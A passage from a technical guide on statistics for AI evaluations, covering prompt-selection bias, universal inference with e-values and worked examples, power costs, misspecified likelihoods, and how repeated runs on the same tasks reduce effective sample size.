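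The proof does not depend on how the evaluator chose the prompt. The evaluator can use an automatic search, read transcripts or follow a hunch, and nobody has to count the options. This is the main advantage over the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the 20 prompts on all the data at a level of 0.05/20 and requires a complete list of what the evaluator tried.

When such a list exists, the two methods can have similar power. Let s be the standard error of one prompt's score on the full data. By the normal approximation, the correction has 80% power for a prompt that is 3.6s above the threshold. An even split has the same power at 3.5s, provided D₁ leads to that prompt. With five prompts, the correction needs only 3.2s and is the better choice. With 100, it needs 4.1s, while the split still needs 3.5s.

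Subgroups are harder to test this way because splitting leaves few tasks in each. If a benchmark has 20 topics with 25 tasks each, an evaluator who uses half the tasks to find a system's best topic will have only 12 or 13 tasks left on that topic for the test. With 12 tasks, an exact test needs 10 successes to reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 50%. Splitting Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models would leave eight or nine for testing a breakpoint, which is probably too few to be useful.

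If the claim is about a fixed list of tasks, splitting the list changes the claim, because D₀ then covers only half of the tasks. The evaluator can instead run each task at least twice and split each task's runs between the two parts, so that both parts cover the whole list.

The guarantee also covers only one use of D₀. If an evaluator gets a disappointing result on D₀ and then tries another prompt, D₀ has influenced the choice of prompt, so the next test needs new data.

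### How much selection raises scores

Selection raises a score even though the model hasn't changed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about prompts. The model's parameters stay fixed while researchers compare prompts, so the purpose of separate evaluation data is to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the reported score, not to stop the model from learning the answers.

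Leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model's score usually reflects both ability and luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of luck on 14 benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, used one half to find the leading model, then scored that model on the other half. The average gap between the leader's two scores was 2.4 percentage points. A full leaderboard has twice as many tasks as each half, which should shrink the bias by a factor of about √2, to 1.7 points.

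Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap method to estimate that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven increases may still have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence for them. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't reduce this bias, because it comes from chance variation, not leaked answers.

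Published figures for prompt searches need more careful interpretation. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When they reported the best prompt's score on the same questions they had used to pick it, the mathematics result was 3.1 points above their reference value with random search and 1.4 points above it with DSPy, an automatic prompt optimiser.

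But the reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the true score of the best one. The weights are so even that two prompts scoring 30% and 35% would count for 49% and 51%. Much of the gap is therefore the difference between the best prompt and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeatedly picking the best prompt on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest, which gives a more informative comparison. The average of these scores was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the same-data score in both subjects and with both search methods. Even this gap slightly overstates the luck, because a search with fewer questions finds slightly worse prompts.

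A single split tests whether a particular prompt works well. An average over many splits, each of which may pick a different prompt, gives more evidence about whether the tuning procedure tends to produce prompts that work well, which is a different claim.

A small selection effect can still decide whether a team adopts a new prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes several searches for a better prompt for a language model that checks AI-written clinical notes. Prompts that gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations used for selection showed no such gain on 47 held-out ones. One apparent gain of 5.2 points came from 8 wins and 3 losses, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23. In the first search, the researchers saved the new prompt before checking it on held-out data, and it later raised false alarms 21.9% of the time on new cases. By the third search,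 they required a new prompt to beat the old one on the held-out data, and they adopted no new prompt.

They also kept all material from one consultation in the same part, since two notes about the same visit are not independent. (A later section covers this kind of dependence.)

### The universal inference recipe

Splitting only helps if the evaluator has a valid test to run on D₀. For a success rate, the exact binomial test is valid. For many of the irregular null hypotheses in the last section, no such test exists. Even after using D₁ to guess what the memorised items look like, the evaluator still needs a cut-off that is valid for *every* distribution in the null hypothesis.

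Wasserman and colleagues found a cut-off that is the same for every model. Their method, *universal inference*, has four steps:

1. Fit an alternative distribution q̂ to D₁, by any method.
2. Among the distributions in the null hypothesis, find the one that gives D₀ the highest probability. Call it p̂.
3. Calculate the *split likelihood ratio* on D₀, U = ∏ q̂(Xᵢ)/p̂(Xᵢ), where the product runs over the observations Xᵢ in D₀.
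4. Reject the null hypothesis if U exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

In machine-learning terms, D₁ is a training sample and D₀ is a validation sample. The null distribution has an advantage because the evaluator fits it to D₀, the same data used to compare the two distributions, but fits the alternative only to D₁.

To see why the test is valid, suppose the null hypothesis is true and the data come from some distribution p* in it. Since p̂ is the best-fitting null distribution on D₀, it gives D₀ at least as high a probability as p* does. Replacing p̂ with p* in the denominator can therefore only make the ratio larger:

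U ≤ ∏ q̂(Xᵢ)/p*(Xᵢ).

Now take D₁ as given, so that q̂ is a fixed distribution. For one observation, the expected value of the ratio on the right is

Σₓ p*(x) × q̂(x)/p*(x) = Σₓ q̂(x) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the outcomes that are possible under p*. (For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.) With a fair coin and an alternative of 80% heads, for example, heads gives a ratio of 1.6 and tails gives 0.4, for an average of exactly 1. Since the observations are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, which is also at most 1. This is true for every possible D₁, so the expected value of U is at most 1 overall.

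The last step is *Markov's inequality*, the argument that gave the betting test its cut-off of 20. Since U can't be negative and its expected value is at most 1,

P(U ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

### What an e-value is

U is therefore an *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The capital in the betting test is also an e-value. Large e-values, like small p-values, are evidence against the null hypothesis.

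The average of several e-values is an e-value, even if they come from overlapping data, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If they come from independent data, their product is an e-value too. The reciprocal of an e-value, capped at 1, is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* converts an ordinary level-α test into an e-value that equals 1/α when the test rejects and 0 when it doesn't. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value is at most α × 1/α = 1. This conversion will help below to combine the results of several splits.

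### Why the proof needs no regularity conditions

Wilks's theorem depends on the shape of the likelihood near its peak, so it fails when a parameter sits at the edge of its range or has no effect on the data. The proof above requires only that probabilities sum to 1, that the best-fitting null distribution fits at least as well as the true one, and that q̂ is fixed before D₀ is used, so it holds whatever the shape of the likelihood. The test also remains valid when many parameter values describe the same distribution, because the ratio depends only on the probabilities that the distributions assign to the data.

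The split is essential. If an evaluator fits the success rate to all 20 runs and compares it with a true rate of 50% on those same runs, the expected value of the likelihood ratio is about 6.3 instead of 1, so Markov's inequality no longer gives the required limit.

Taking twice the logarithm of the split ratio puts it on the same scale as the likelihood-ratio statistic λ. The 5% cut-off becomes 2 ln 20 ≈ 5.99, and Shi and Drton stress that it doesn't depend on the model or the true parameter. It happens to equal the chi-squared cut-off for two degrees of freedom, but here it applies however many extra parameters the richer model has.

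The cut-off doesn't rise with the number of parameters, even though more parameters give the alternative more ways to fit noise. The noise in D₁ doesn't repeat in D₀, so overfitting to it makes the alternative's predictions on D₀ worse. For example, a null hypothesis might fix the means of d normal variables with known variances. When it is true, the ordinary λ averages d, while twice the logarithm of the split ratio averages −d if the data are split evenly.

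The proof does require D₀ to be independent of D₁, or at least that the evaluator can calculate the probability of D₀ given D₁. The second version covers tasks drawn without replacement from a fixed list. The null hypothesis must also contain the true distribution whenever the claim being tested is false. (The next section looks at what happens when it doesn't.)

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to reject the hypothesis that a system's success rate is 50% or less, and has split 40 independent runs into two halves, D₀ and D₁. The system succeeds in 16 of the 20 runs in D₁ and 15 of the 20 in D₀.

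The best-fitting alternative on D₁ is a success rate of 16/20 = 0.8. On D₀, the observed rate is 0.75, so the closest the null hypothesis can get is 0.5. Each success in D₀ multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4:

U = 1.6¹⁵ × 0.4⁵ = 11.8.

This is below 20, so the test doesn't reject. Swapping the halves means fitting a rate of 0.75 to the 15 successes and evaluating it on the half with 16:

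U = 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 41.1.

The average of the two is 26.4, which is above 20, so an evaluator who planned to average them can reject the null hypothesis. Wasserman and colleagues call this version *cross-fitting*.

Reporting only the 41.1 would be invalid, because the larger of two e-values can reach 20 up to 10% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two e-values to get 485 would also be invalid, because both use all 40 runs and so aren't independent.

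This claim did not need universal inference, which is for problems that have no exact test. The exact binomial p-value for 31 successes in 40 is 0.00034, while the cross-fitted e-value of 26.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.038.

Any estimate computed from D₁ gives a valid test, but a poor one can make U small even when the evidence against the null is strong. If the system had succeeded in all 20 runs in D₁ and 19 of the 20 in D₀, the fitted success rate would be 100%. That rate makes any failure impossible, so U would be 0 despite 39 successes in 40 runs. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to D₁ changes the fitted rate to 21/22 and raises U to about 19,700. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* recommends this kind of smoothing by default, using a Bayesian estimate whose prior covers all the alternatives.

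### Removing the luck of the split

The result can depend heavily on which runs land in which half. With 31 successes in 40 runs, the split ratio ranges from 0 to 66 depending on how the runs are divided into equal halves. A single random split rejects the null hypothesis almost exactly half the time. Wasserman and colleagues note that this instability has been called the "p-value lottery".

In this example, cross-fitting removes most of the result's dependence on the random split, and the test rejects the null hypothesis for 98% of the possible splits. Averaging U over many random splits reduces that dependence further, and the average is still an e-value however much the splits overlap. Only the success counts matter here, so we can calculate the exact average over all splits into equal halves.

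| Method, for 31 successes in 40 runs | Result | Rejects "at most 50%" at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| One split (16 in D₁, 15 in D₀) | e-value 11.8 | No |
| Cross-fitting on the same split | e-value 26.4 | Yes |
| Average over all even splits | e-value 28.6 | Yes |
| Average over all alternatives, no split | e-value 98 | Yes |
| Exact binomial test | p-value 0.00034 | Yes |

The method in the fourth row does not split the data. The evaluator averages the likelihood of all 40 runs over every success rate from 0 to 1, instead of using D₁ to pick one alternative. The weights are fixed in advance and are equal here. The result is an e-value because each alternative gives an e-value on its own. This works well for a single success rate, but Wasserman and colleagues point out that the average is usually too hard to compute for the irregular models of the last section.

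Another variant is *K-fold* splitting, where the evaluator divides the data into K parts, evaluates the ratio on each part using an alternative fitted on the others, and averages the K results. If an evaluator tried every variant and reported the largest e-value, the guarantee would no longer hold. Wasserman and colleagues suggest cross-fitting as the default mainly because it is simple and leaves the evaluator fewer choices.

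The evaluator doesn't have to fix the number of random splits in advance. If every split follows the same procedure, the evaluator can generate them one by one, keep a running average of U, and reject as soon as the average reaches 1/α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that this keeps the false positive rate at or below α, using a version of Markov's inequality for exchangeable variables. The average has to include every split generated so far, starting with the first. This result applies only to extra splits of the same data, and a later section discusses collecting more data.

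E-values can also combine ordinary split tests, such as the test of the best prompt. Each split gets an e-value of 40 if the test on D₀ has a p-value of 0.025 or less, and 0 otherwise. The average of these e-values reaches 20, which is enough to reject at the 5% level, exactly when at least half of the splits reject at the 2.5% level. An evaluator can therefore repeat the whole procedure on many random splits and reject if at least half of them do. Since different splits may pick different prompts, the conclusion is only that *some* prompt on the list beats the threshold.

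A common default is to split the data in half. For the means of normally distributed data, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a formula for the share to put in D₀ to get the smallest 95% confidence sets. That share is 73% with one unknown mean and 56% with ten. It approaches one half as the number of unknown means grows, because finding a good alternative then takes more data in D₁.

### Unknowns, bounds and counting populations

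Many null hypotheses leave some parameters unspecified, such as the disagreement rate between two equally accurate systems. Step 2 of the recipe already handles this by setting those parameters to the values that fit D₀ best, which gives the *profile likelihood*.

Suppose two systems attempt 100 tasks, and in each half of 50 they disagree on 16, with system A winning 12. The best-fitting null distribution keeps the disagreement rate at 16/50 and gives each system half of the wins. Tasks where the systems agree multiply the ratio by 1, so U = 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴ = 8.1. Swapping the halves gives the same value, and the universal test doesn't reject. The older exact McNemar test is again better. It uses all 32 disagreements, of which A won 24, and has a one-sided p-value of 0.0035.

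When the null model is hard to fit, software may not find the best-fitting null distribution. A poor null fit makes U too large, which can cause the test to reject a true null too often. Wasserman and colleagues note that any upper bound on the maximum null likelihood can safely replace it in the denominator, since this can only make U smaller. A poor fit of q̂ on D₁ only reduces power, so an evaluator short of time should prioritize fitting the null model.

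An evaluator can also use the recipe to count populations. The evaluator first tests "one population" against two, then "at most two" against three, and so on, stopping at the first hypothesis the test doesn't reject. If the test rejects "one" and "at most two" but not "at most three", the evaluator can claim that there are at least three populations.

Testing "one population", then "at most two", and so on until a test fails to reject requires no correction for multiple testing. If there are really three populations, rejecting "one" and "at most two" is correct. The first possible false rejection is of "at most three", and that test has an error rate of at most 5%. Any later false rejection can happen only after that one, so the chance of making any is also at most 5%. Wasserman and colleagues list the number of factors in a factor model as another use, so an evaluator could apply the same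 sequence to the claim that benchmarks measure more than one ability.

Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, use repeated splits to test whether predictions are *calibrated*. A language model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. They work on insurance claims, where they don't expect the classical likelihood-ratio statistic to follow a chi-squared distribution, so they would have to simulate its cut-off. Their test uses a cut-off of 1/α instead. It assumes that higher predictions go with higher average outcomes, which an evaluator would have to check before using the test on a model's stated confidence.

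### Testing for memorised items

In the last section's example, the scores of ordinary items followed a standard normal distribution. Under the alternative hypothesis, the system had memorised a share w of the items, which raised the scores of those items by t on average.

To apply universal inference, the evaluator randomly divides the items into D₁ and D₀ and fits w and t to D₁. Suppose the fit gives w = 0.2 and t = 3. The null hypothesis contains only one distribution, so there is nothing to fit on D₀. An item in D₀ with score x multiplies the ratio by

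0.8 + 0.2 × e^(3x − 4.5).

Each item in D₀ with a score of 0 multiplies U by 0.80, and each item with a score of 3 multiplies U by 18.8. If D₀ had 16 items at 0 and 4 at 3, U would be about 3,700. If all 20 were at 0, U would be 0.012. The evaluator then swaps the halves, computes the ratio again, and rejects the null hypothesis if the average of the two ratios exceeds 20.

If the mean and variance of ordinary scores are unknown, the best-fitting null distribution is the normal curve with the mean and variance observed in D₀, so there is no risk of a bad null fit. The two memorisation parameters no longer cause the earlier problem, because the evaluator fixes both using D₁. The software's minimum variance also no longer affects validity. If the fit on D₁ places a very narrow population on one item, that population adds almost nothing to the probability of the items in D₀.

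But simulation still works in this case. If the evaluator standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, their distribution no longer depends on the unknown values. Simulating standardised normal scores therefore gives an exact cut-off without splitting the data, provided the fitting procedure doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

Universal inference is useful when the null hypothesis is too complicated for that trick. Suppose the benchmark mixes multiple-choice and free-response items, so that ordinary scores already form two populations. The evaluator must then test "at most two populations" against three, and the distribution of λ can depend on the unknown sizes and positions of the two ordinary populations. The cut-off for the split ratio is still 20. However, the null model must either set a minimum variance or give every population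 the same variance. Otherwise its likelihood on D₀ can be infinite, in which case U is 0 and the test never rejects. Wasserman and colleagues suggest smoothing the likelihood as another solution.

The recipe can also partly answer the earlier objection that skewed scores look like two normal populations even when the system has memorised nothing. The null hypothesis can allow any *log-concave* density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, instead of only a normal one. This includes normal and uniform distributions and many skewed ones, such as the exponential. Software can find the best-fitting log-concave density efficiently. As far as Wasserman and colleagues know, universal inference was the first test of this hypothesis with a finite-sample guarantee.

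The wider null hypothesis makes memorisation harder to detect. A mixture of Normal(0, 1) and Normal(t, 1) is log-concave whenever t is 2 or less, whatever share of the items is memorised. So if memorisation raises scores by at most two standard deviations, the null hypothesis is true, and a valid test can't reliably reject it however many items are used. A rejection would show only that the scores don't follow a log-concave distribution. To attribute that to memorisation, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as that the same pattern doesn't appear on items written after the system was trained.

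## How much power does universal inference lose, and when does its guarantee fail?

Universal inference uses the same cut-off for every model, and that cut-off is stricter than most problems need. Splitting the data also leaves less of it for the test. The loss of power can be modest or severe, depending mainly on how many parameters the models have.

### The cost for a single average

Suppose an evaluator has many scores, knows their standard deviation, and wants to test whether their true mean equals a particular value. The ordinary test rejects when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from that value. These are large-sample calculations for the same two-sided test, all at the 5% level:

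| Test | False positive rate | Power when the ordinary test has 80% | Data needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 5% | 80% | 1× |
| Universal, one even split | 0.09% | 22% | 3.3× |
| Universal, average over all even splits | 0.07% | 28% | 2.3× |
| The same average with a randomised cut-off (explained below) | 4.9% | 48% | 1.8× |

The false positive rates in the middle rows are tiny because Markov's inequality covers even the worst case, a statistic that is always either 0 or 20. Once the evaluator has fitted the alternative to D₁, the logarithm of the split ratio U instead follows a normal distribution with mean −s²/2 and standard deviation s, where s measures how far the fitted alternative is from the null hypothesis. The chance that U exceeds 20 is highest at s = 2.45, where it is only 0.7%.

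### The cost with many parameters

Wasserman and colleagues compare the sizes of universal and classical confidence sets for d unknown means. With n observations and an even split, the squared radius of the universal set averages 4(ln 20 + d)/n. This is 4.2 times the classical squared radius when d = 1, 2.8 times when d = 10, and close to 4 times when d is very large. Because both squared radii are proportional to 1/n, the universal set needs roughly three to four times as much data for the same precision.

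Detecting an effect can cost far more than that. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, worked out how the split ratio behaves in large samples from regular models. Let d be the number of parameters in the full model, k the number that the null hypothesis leaves free, and m the share of the data in D₀. Let δ be the strength of the evidence against the null hypothesis, which is zero if the hypothesis is true and otherwise grows in proportion to the sample size. Then

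- the ordinary statistic λ averages δ + d − k;
- twice the logarithm of U averages mδ − k − d × m/(1 − m).

The term −k appears because the null model's free parameters are fitted to D₀. The last term is the loss from estimating all d parameters from D₁ alone.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that 100 means are all zero. The ordinary statistic reaches its cut-off of 124, on average, when δ is 24. With an even split, the universal statistic reaches its cut-off of 5.99 only when δ is 212, which takes almost nine times as much data. The "four times" figure describes how precisely the method locates the means, and it badly understates how much more data is needed to detect that they aren't zero.

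### Choosing how to split the data

Strieder and Drton report that an even split works well with few parameters, but that with many parameters it is often better to put less than half of the data in D₀. The best share also depends on k, which the earlier formula for confidence sets does not include.

One of their examples has 12 measured variables, which could be 12 benchmarks. The null hypothesis is that a single factor explains the correlations (24 parameters), and the alternative allows any correlations (78 parameters). Their method puts 41% of the data in D₀, while the confidence-set formula puts 51% there. In simulations with 2,000 data points, the 41% split had more power, even in the irregular case where only two variables depended strongly on the first factor.

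But a better split recovers only a little of the lost power. By the formula above, the universal statistic reaches its cut-off at a δ of about 205 with the 41% split and 218 with the 51% split. The ordinary test needs a δ of only 18 when its large-sample cut-off is valid. An evaluator testing whether benchmarks measure one ability would need about eleven times as many AI systems, all independent of each other. Fitting a simpler alternative to D₁, such as a model with two abilities, would reduce the loss of power because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

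### The cost in mixtures

Universal inference is meant for irregular problems, so comparisons on those problems are the most relevant. In their original simulation, Wasserman and colleagues tested one normal population against two, with n = 200 and a 10% level. The data came from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at −μ and μ, each with a standard deviation of 1. The false positive rate was close to zero, and power became reasonable only when μ was above 1. The mixture's density has two peaks only when μ is above 1, so the test had little power against differences too small to produce separate peaks.

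A bootstrap test, which simulated data from the fitted one-population model, had more power. It also kept its false positive rate below 10% in this simulation, but Wasserman and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it does so in general.

Shi and Drton studied the model used earlier for memorised items, in which a share w of the scores is shifted by t. They proved that, for small shifts, universal inference can detect effects of the same order of magnitude as the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. If the data are split evenly, w × t has to be √2 times as large as the ordinary test requires, which corresponds to needing roughly twice as much data.

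At realistic sample sizes, the gap is wider than this result suggests. In one simulation, 23% of 1,000 scores were shifted by 0.38 standard deviations. The ordinary test, with a cut-off designed for this model, detected the mixture 78% of the time, and universal inference detected it 22% of the time. The false positive rate was 5.5% for the ordinary test and 0.2% for universal inference. Even with ten million scores and a correspondingly weaker effect, the ordinary test had 84% power and universal inference had 38%.

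Shi and Drton also derived a large-sample cut-off for the split ratio in this model. On the scale of λ, it is about 2.6 at this sample size, compared with 5.99 for the universal cut-off. Using it raised the power from 22% to 50%, so the universal cut-off accounts for about half of the gap and splitting for the rest. With so few parameters, a larger D₀ raised the power, which was 26% with 60% of the data in D₀ and 16% with 40%.

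A simple one-sided test of whether the average score exceeds zero would have suited this effect better than either test. The shift raises the average by 0.088, or 2.8 standard errors, which would have given the one-sided test about 87% power. Using it requires knowing that ordinary scores average zero and that memorisation raises them.

### Why different splits give different verdicts

A random split adds noise. If the strongest scores land in D₁, the fitted alternative is too extreme and the scores left in D₀ are too weak to support it. The alternative is more modest and fits the test data well if those scores land in D₀ instead.

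Two evaluators with identical data could easily publish opposite conclusions because they split it differently, even when the evidence is very strong. If the observed mean is four standard errors from the null value (an ordinary p-value of 0.00006), a test using a single random split rejects the null hypothesis only 67% of the time. At three standard errors (p = 0.0027), it rejects 4% of the time.

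Averaging U over all even splits removes this problem, as in the 40-run example. The test then rejects when the mean is more than 3.39 standard errors from the null value. This cut-off is still much stricter than the ordinary 1.96 because the averaged test still relies on Markov's inequality.

For some statistical models, universal inference needs at least two splits to give a useful answer. Suppose run times are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, and the fitted alternative sets the maximum at the longest time in D₁. With probability one half, D₀ contains a longer run. That run is impossible under the alternative, so U is zero and the confidence set includes every possible maximum. Wasserman and colleagues show that swapping the halves and averaging the two ratios fixes this, because exactly one of the ratios is zero.

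In the 12-variable example, Strieder and Drton found that repeated random splits with 41% of the data in D₀ had more power than cross-fitting. However, their version of cross-fitting averages the logarithms of the two ratios, while the original version averages the ratios themselves. Averaging the logarithms is still valid, but it never gives a larger result, so the comparison may understate the power of the original version.

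### A randomised cut-off

The evaluator can recover some power by choosing the cut-off at random. In *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, Ramdas and Manole (2023) draw a number R uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and reject when U is at least R/α. At the 5% level, the cut-off is 20R instead of 20.

For a given U, the probability that R is at most αU is the smaller of αU and 1. The overall probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is therefore at most α times the expected value of U, and this product is at most α because U has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. At α = 0.05, an e-value of 10 leads to rejection half the time, and the 11.8 from the single split in the last section leads to rejection 59% of the time.

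When Ramdas and Manole tested whether 500 scores came from one population or two, the randomised cut-off raised the power of averaged splits by up to about 15 percentage points. In the single-mean example, it raises power from 28% to 48% and brings the false positive rate to almost exactly 5%. Power is still well below the ordinary test's 80% because many of the extra rejections come from a favourable draw of R rather than from stronger evidence.

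An evaluator could redraw R until the test rejects. With an e-value of 10, five draws give a 97% chance of at least one rejection. To prevent this, Ramdas and Manole suggest a central repository of random numbers, where users would have to use every number they request. For continuous scores, the evaluator can also replace R with the rank of a prespecified score among the scores in D₀, which leaves nothing to redraw.

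Averaging the randomised p-value R/U over many draws of R doesn't help either. The average approaches 1/(2U), but an average of dependent p-values generally has to be doubled to be valid, which gives back the original p-value, 1/U.

A randomised cut-off makes sense in software that runs thousands of tests, where only the long-run error rate matters. It would be hard to defend for a single safety decision, since two developers with the same e-value of 10 could receive opposite verdicts.

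### When the likelihood is wrong

The guarantee can fail if the null model leaves out the true distribution, because U can then become large even when the claim is false.

More data make this worse. In the memorisation example, suppose ordinary scores are skewed, and two normal populations fit them better than one by an average log-likelihood of 0.05 per item. With a well-fitted alternative, each item in D₀ then multiplies U by about e^0.05 on average, so U typically passes 20 after about 60 items, even though the system has memorised nothing.

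If no distribution in the model is right, a natural target is the one closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives new data the highest average log-likelihood. Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, shows that a 95% universal confidence set need not contain this target 95% of the time. When a normal approximation applies, the probability of missing it is about

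1 − Φ(1.645 + r),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and r depends on the model, the true distribution and the sample size. At r = 0, the set misses the target 5% of the time. At r = 1.5 it does so 0.08% of the time, and at r = −0.5, 12.6% of the time. The same method can therefore be far too cautious or invalid.

Takatsu's remedy estimates the statistic's standard error, corrects its bias and replaces Markov's inequality with the central limit theorem. This gives the right coverage in large samples even when the likelihood is wrong, provided that the product of two estimation errors is small enough, but it gives up the finite-sample guarantee. Wasserman and colleagues show that the original guarantee still holds under a wrong likelihood when the model contains every mixture of its own members and the closest distribution is in the model. The set of all distributions with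 a given median meets the first condition, but the family of normal distributions doesn't.

#### Partial credit

Evaluation scores often break the pass/fail model, though not always with bad results. Suppose an evaluator puts a partial-credit score x, between 0 and 1, into the formula for pass/fail results. To compare an alternative success rate q with a null rate p, each task contributes

(q/p)^x × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(1 − x).

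Between x = 0 and x = 1, this curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. If p is the true mean score, the line's expected height is exactly 1, so the curve's expected value is at most 1. Universal inference therefore remains valid for claims about the mean score when tasks are independent and share the same mean, even though the likelihood is wrong.

Universal inference loses power on tasks with partial credit. If a system scores 0.8 on each of ten tasks, comparing q = 0.8 (fixed in advance) with a null rate of 0.5 gives an e-value of 6.9. Using the straight line instead gives 21.6, which is enough to reject. The straight line is the same as the betting test with λ = 1.2, so the betting test is the better choice for partial credit. Rounding each score to pass or fail would allow an exact test, but it would change the claim being tested. For example, if 0.5 counts as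 a pass, a system that scores 0.5 on every task has a success rate of 100%.

Counting rubric points as separate runs is more dangerous. Suppose each task has ten points, and a system always earns either all ten or none. The variance of the average is then ten times what it would be if the points were independent. A large-sample test of whether the success rate is 50%, using one even split of the tasks, would have a false positive rate of about 15%. The test is usually conservative enough to tolerate a variance up to about 3.6 times the assumed one, but an evaluator can't count on that. This is one form of dependence, which later sections cover.

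Raising every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 can add protection, and Wasserman and colleagues note that the test stays valid when the model is right. In the rubric example, a power of 1/10 exactly undoes the overcounting, but the evaluator has to know how large the overcounting is to choose the right power.

### When the software misses the best null fit

Even a small error in maximizing the likelihood under the null model can invalidate the test. If the software's maximum log-likelihood is too low by Δ, the reported U is too large by a factor of e^Δ. A shortfall of 3 turns an e-value of 1 into about 20.

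If the evaluator knows that the shortfall is at most Δ, the false positive rate is at most αe^Δ. For α = 5% and Δ = 1, this bound is 13.6%, and raising the cut-off from 20 to about 54 brings it back to 5%. Evaluators usually don't know Δ. Starting the software from many points reduces the risk of a large shortfall, but it can't prove that the software found the best possible fit.

An upper bound on the null likelihood would restore the guarantee, as the last section explained, but the bound has to be fairly tight for the test to have power. Suppose the evaluator tests "at most two normal populations" against three, and bounds the null likelihood by the best fit among mixtures of any number of populations. Those mixtures include the three-population alternative, so U can never exceed 1 and the test never rejects.

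Simulating from a single known null distribution avoids this problem, as long as the evaluator runs the same software on the real and simulated data. A poor fit then only reduces power.

### Which test to choose

An evaluator should use an exact test whenever one fits the claim and the way the data were collected. Exact tests, including those that simulate from a known null distribution, offer the same finite-sample guarantee as universal inference, usually with much more power. As earlier sections showed, they exist for success rates, paired comparisons on single runs and differences between sessions.

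If no exact test exists, the next choice is usually a large-sample test designed for the problem, provided the sample is large and the test's assumptions are plausible. In regular models, Strieder and Drton found that the ordinary likelihood-ratio test beat the split test even when the split test used its own large-sample cut-off instead of the universal one. The evaluator can check the approximation by simulating data under the null hypothesis at the actual sample size.

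A bootstrap that simulates from the fitted null model is a reasonable choice when no reliable formula for the cut-off exists. If the null hypothesis is "at most two populations", the evaluator should measure the bootstrap test's false positive rate in difficult cases, such as when two populations nearly coincide or one is very small. Good results in those cases are evidence that the test is valid, but they don't prove it for every distribution in the null hypothesis.

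Universal inference is most useful when a false positive would have serious consequences, the null hypothesis is irregular with unknown parameters, and the evaluator trusts both the null model and the software that fits it. It also needs plenty of data or a large effect. If a system memorised a fifth of the items and gained three standard deviations on each, a few dozen items could be enough. For a subtle effect, or a model with dozens of parameters, the test will probably fail to reject the null hypothesis even if it is false.

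The evaluator should therefore simulate each test's power and choose one before collecting data. If the evaluator instead runs both a bootstrap test and universal inference at the 5% level and reports whichever rejects, the false positive rate could be as high as 10%, even if each test is valid. Requiring both tests to reject keeps the rate at or below 5% as long as universal inference's assumptions hold, even if the bootstrap is unreliable.

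## Do repeated runs on the same tasks count as independent evidence?

An evaluator with 20 tasks can collect 200 scores by running the system ten times on each. The exact binomial test, like most of the tests so far, assumes independent observations, so the evaluator has to decide whether those scores amount to 200 observations or closer to 20. They count as at least 200 for a claim about those 20 tasks, but usually as far fewer for a claim about the population the tasks came from.

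### What one more run is worth

For the population claim, suppose the tasks are independent random draws, and the runs on any one task are independent of each other. Each task has its own success rate p, with an average of p̄ across the population. As in Miller's framework, V is the variance of the success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs on the same task. For pass/fail scores, W is the average of p(1 − p), and

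V + W = p̄(1 − p̄),

which is the variance of a single run on a random task.

Two runs on the same task share the same p, so if one passes, the other is more likely to pass too. The probability that both pass is the average of p². Subtracting p̄² gives their covariance, which is V. The correlation between them, called the *intraclass correlation*, is therefore

ρ = V / (V + W).

It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the system, and 1 if the system always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

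With n tasks and K runs on each, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score, (V + W/K)/n, becomes

(V + W)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that nK independent runs would have. The second is the *design effect*, which *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish (1965). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

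For 20 tasks with 10 runs each and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 200 runs provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. An evaluator who treats all 200 as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √6.4 = 2.53. A two-sided test at the nominal 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis about 44% of the time, because its threshold of 1.96 estimated standard errors is only 0.77 true standard errors. Switching to exact binomial probabilities doesn't help, because they also assume independence.

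The same 200 runs are worth more when they cover more tasks. These are large-sample calculations with ρ = 0.6:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test that pools all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
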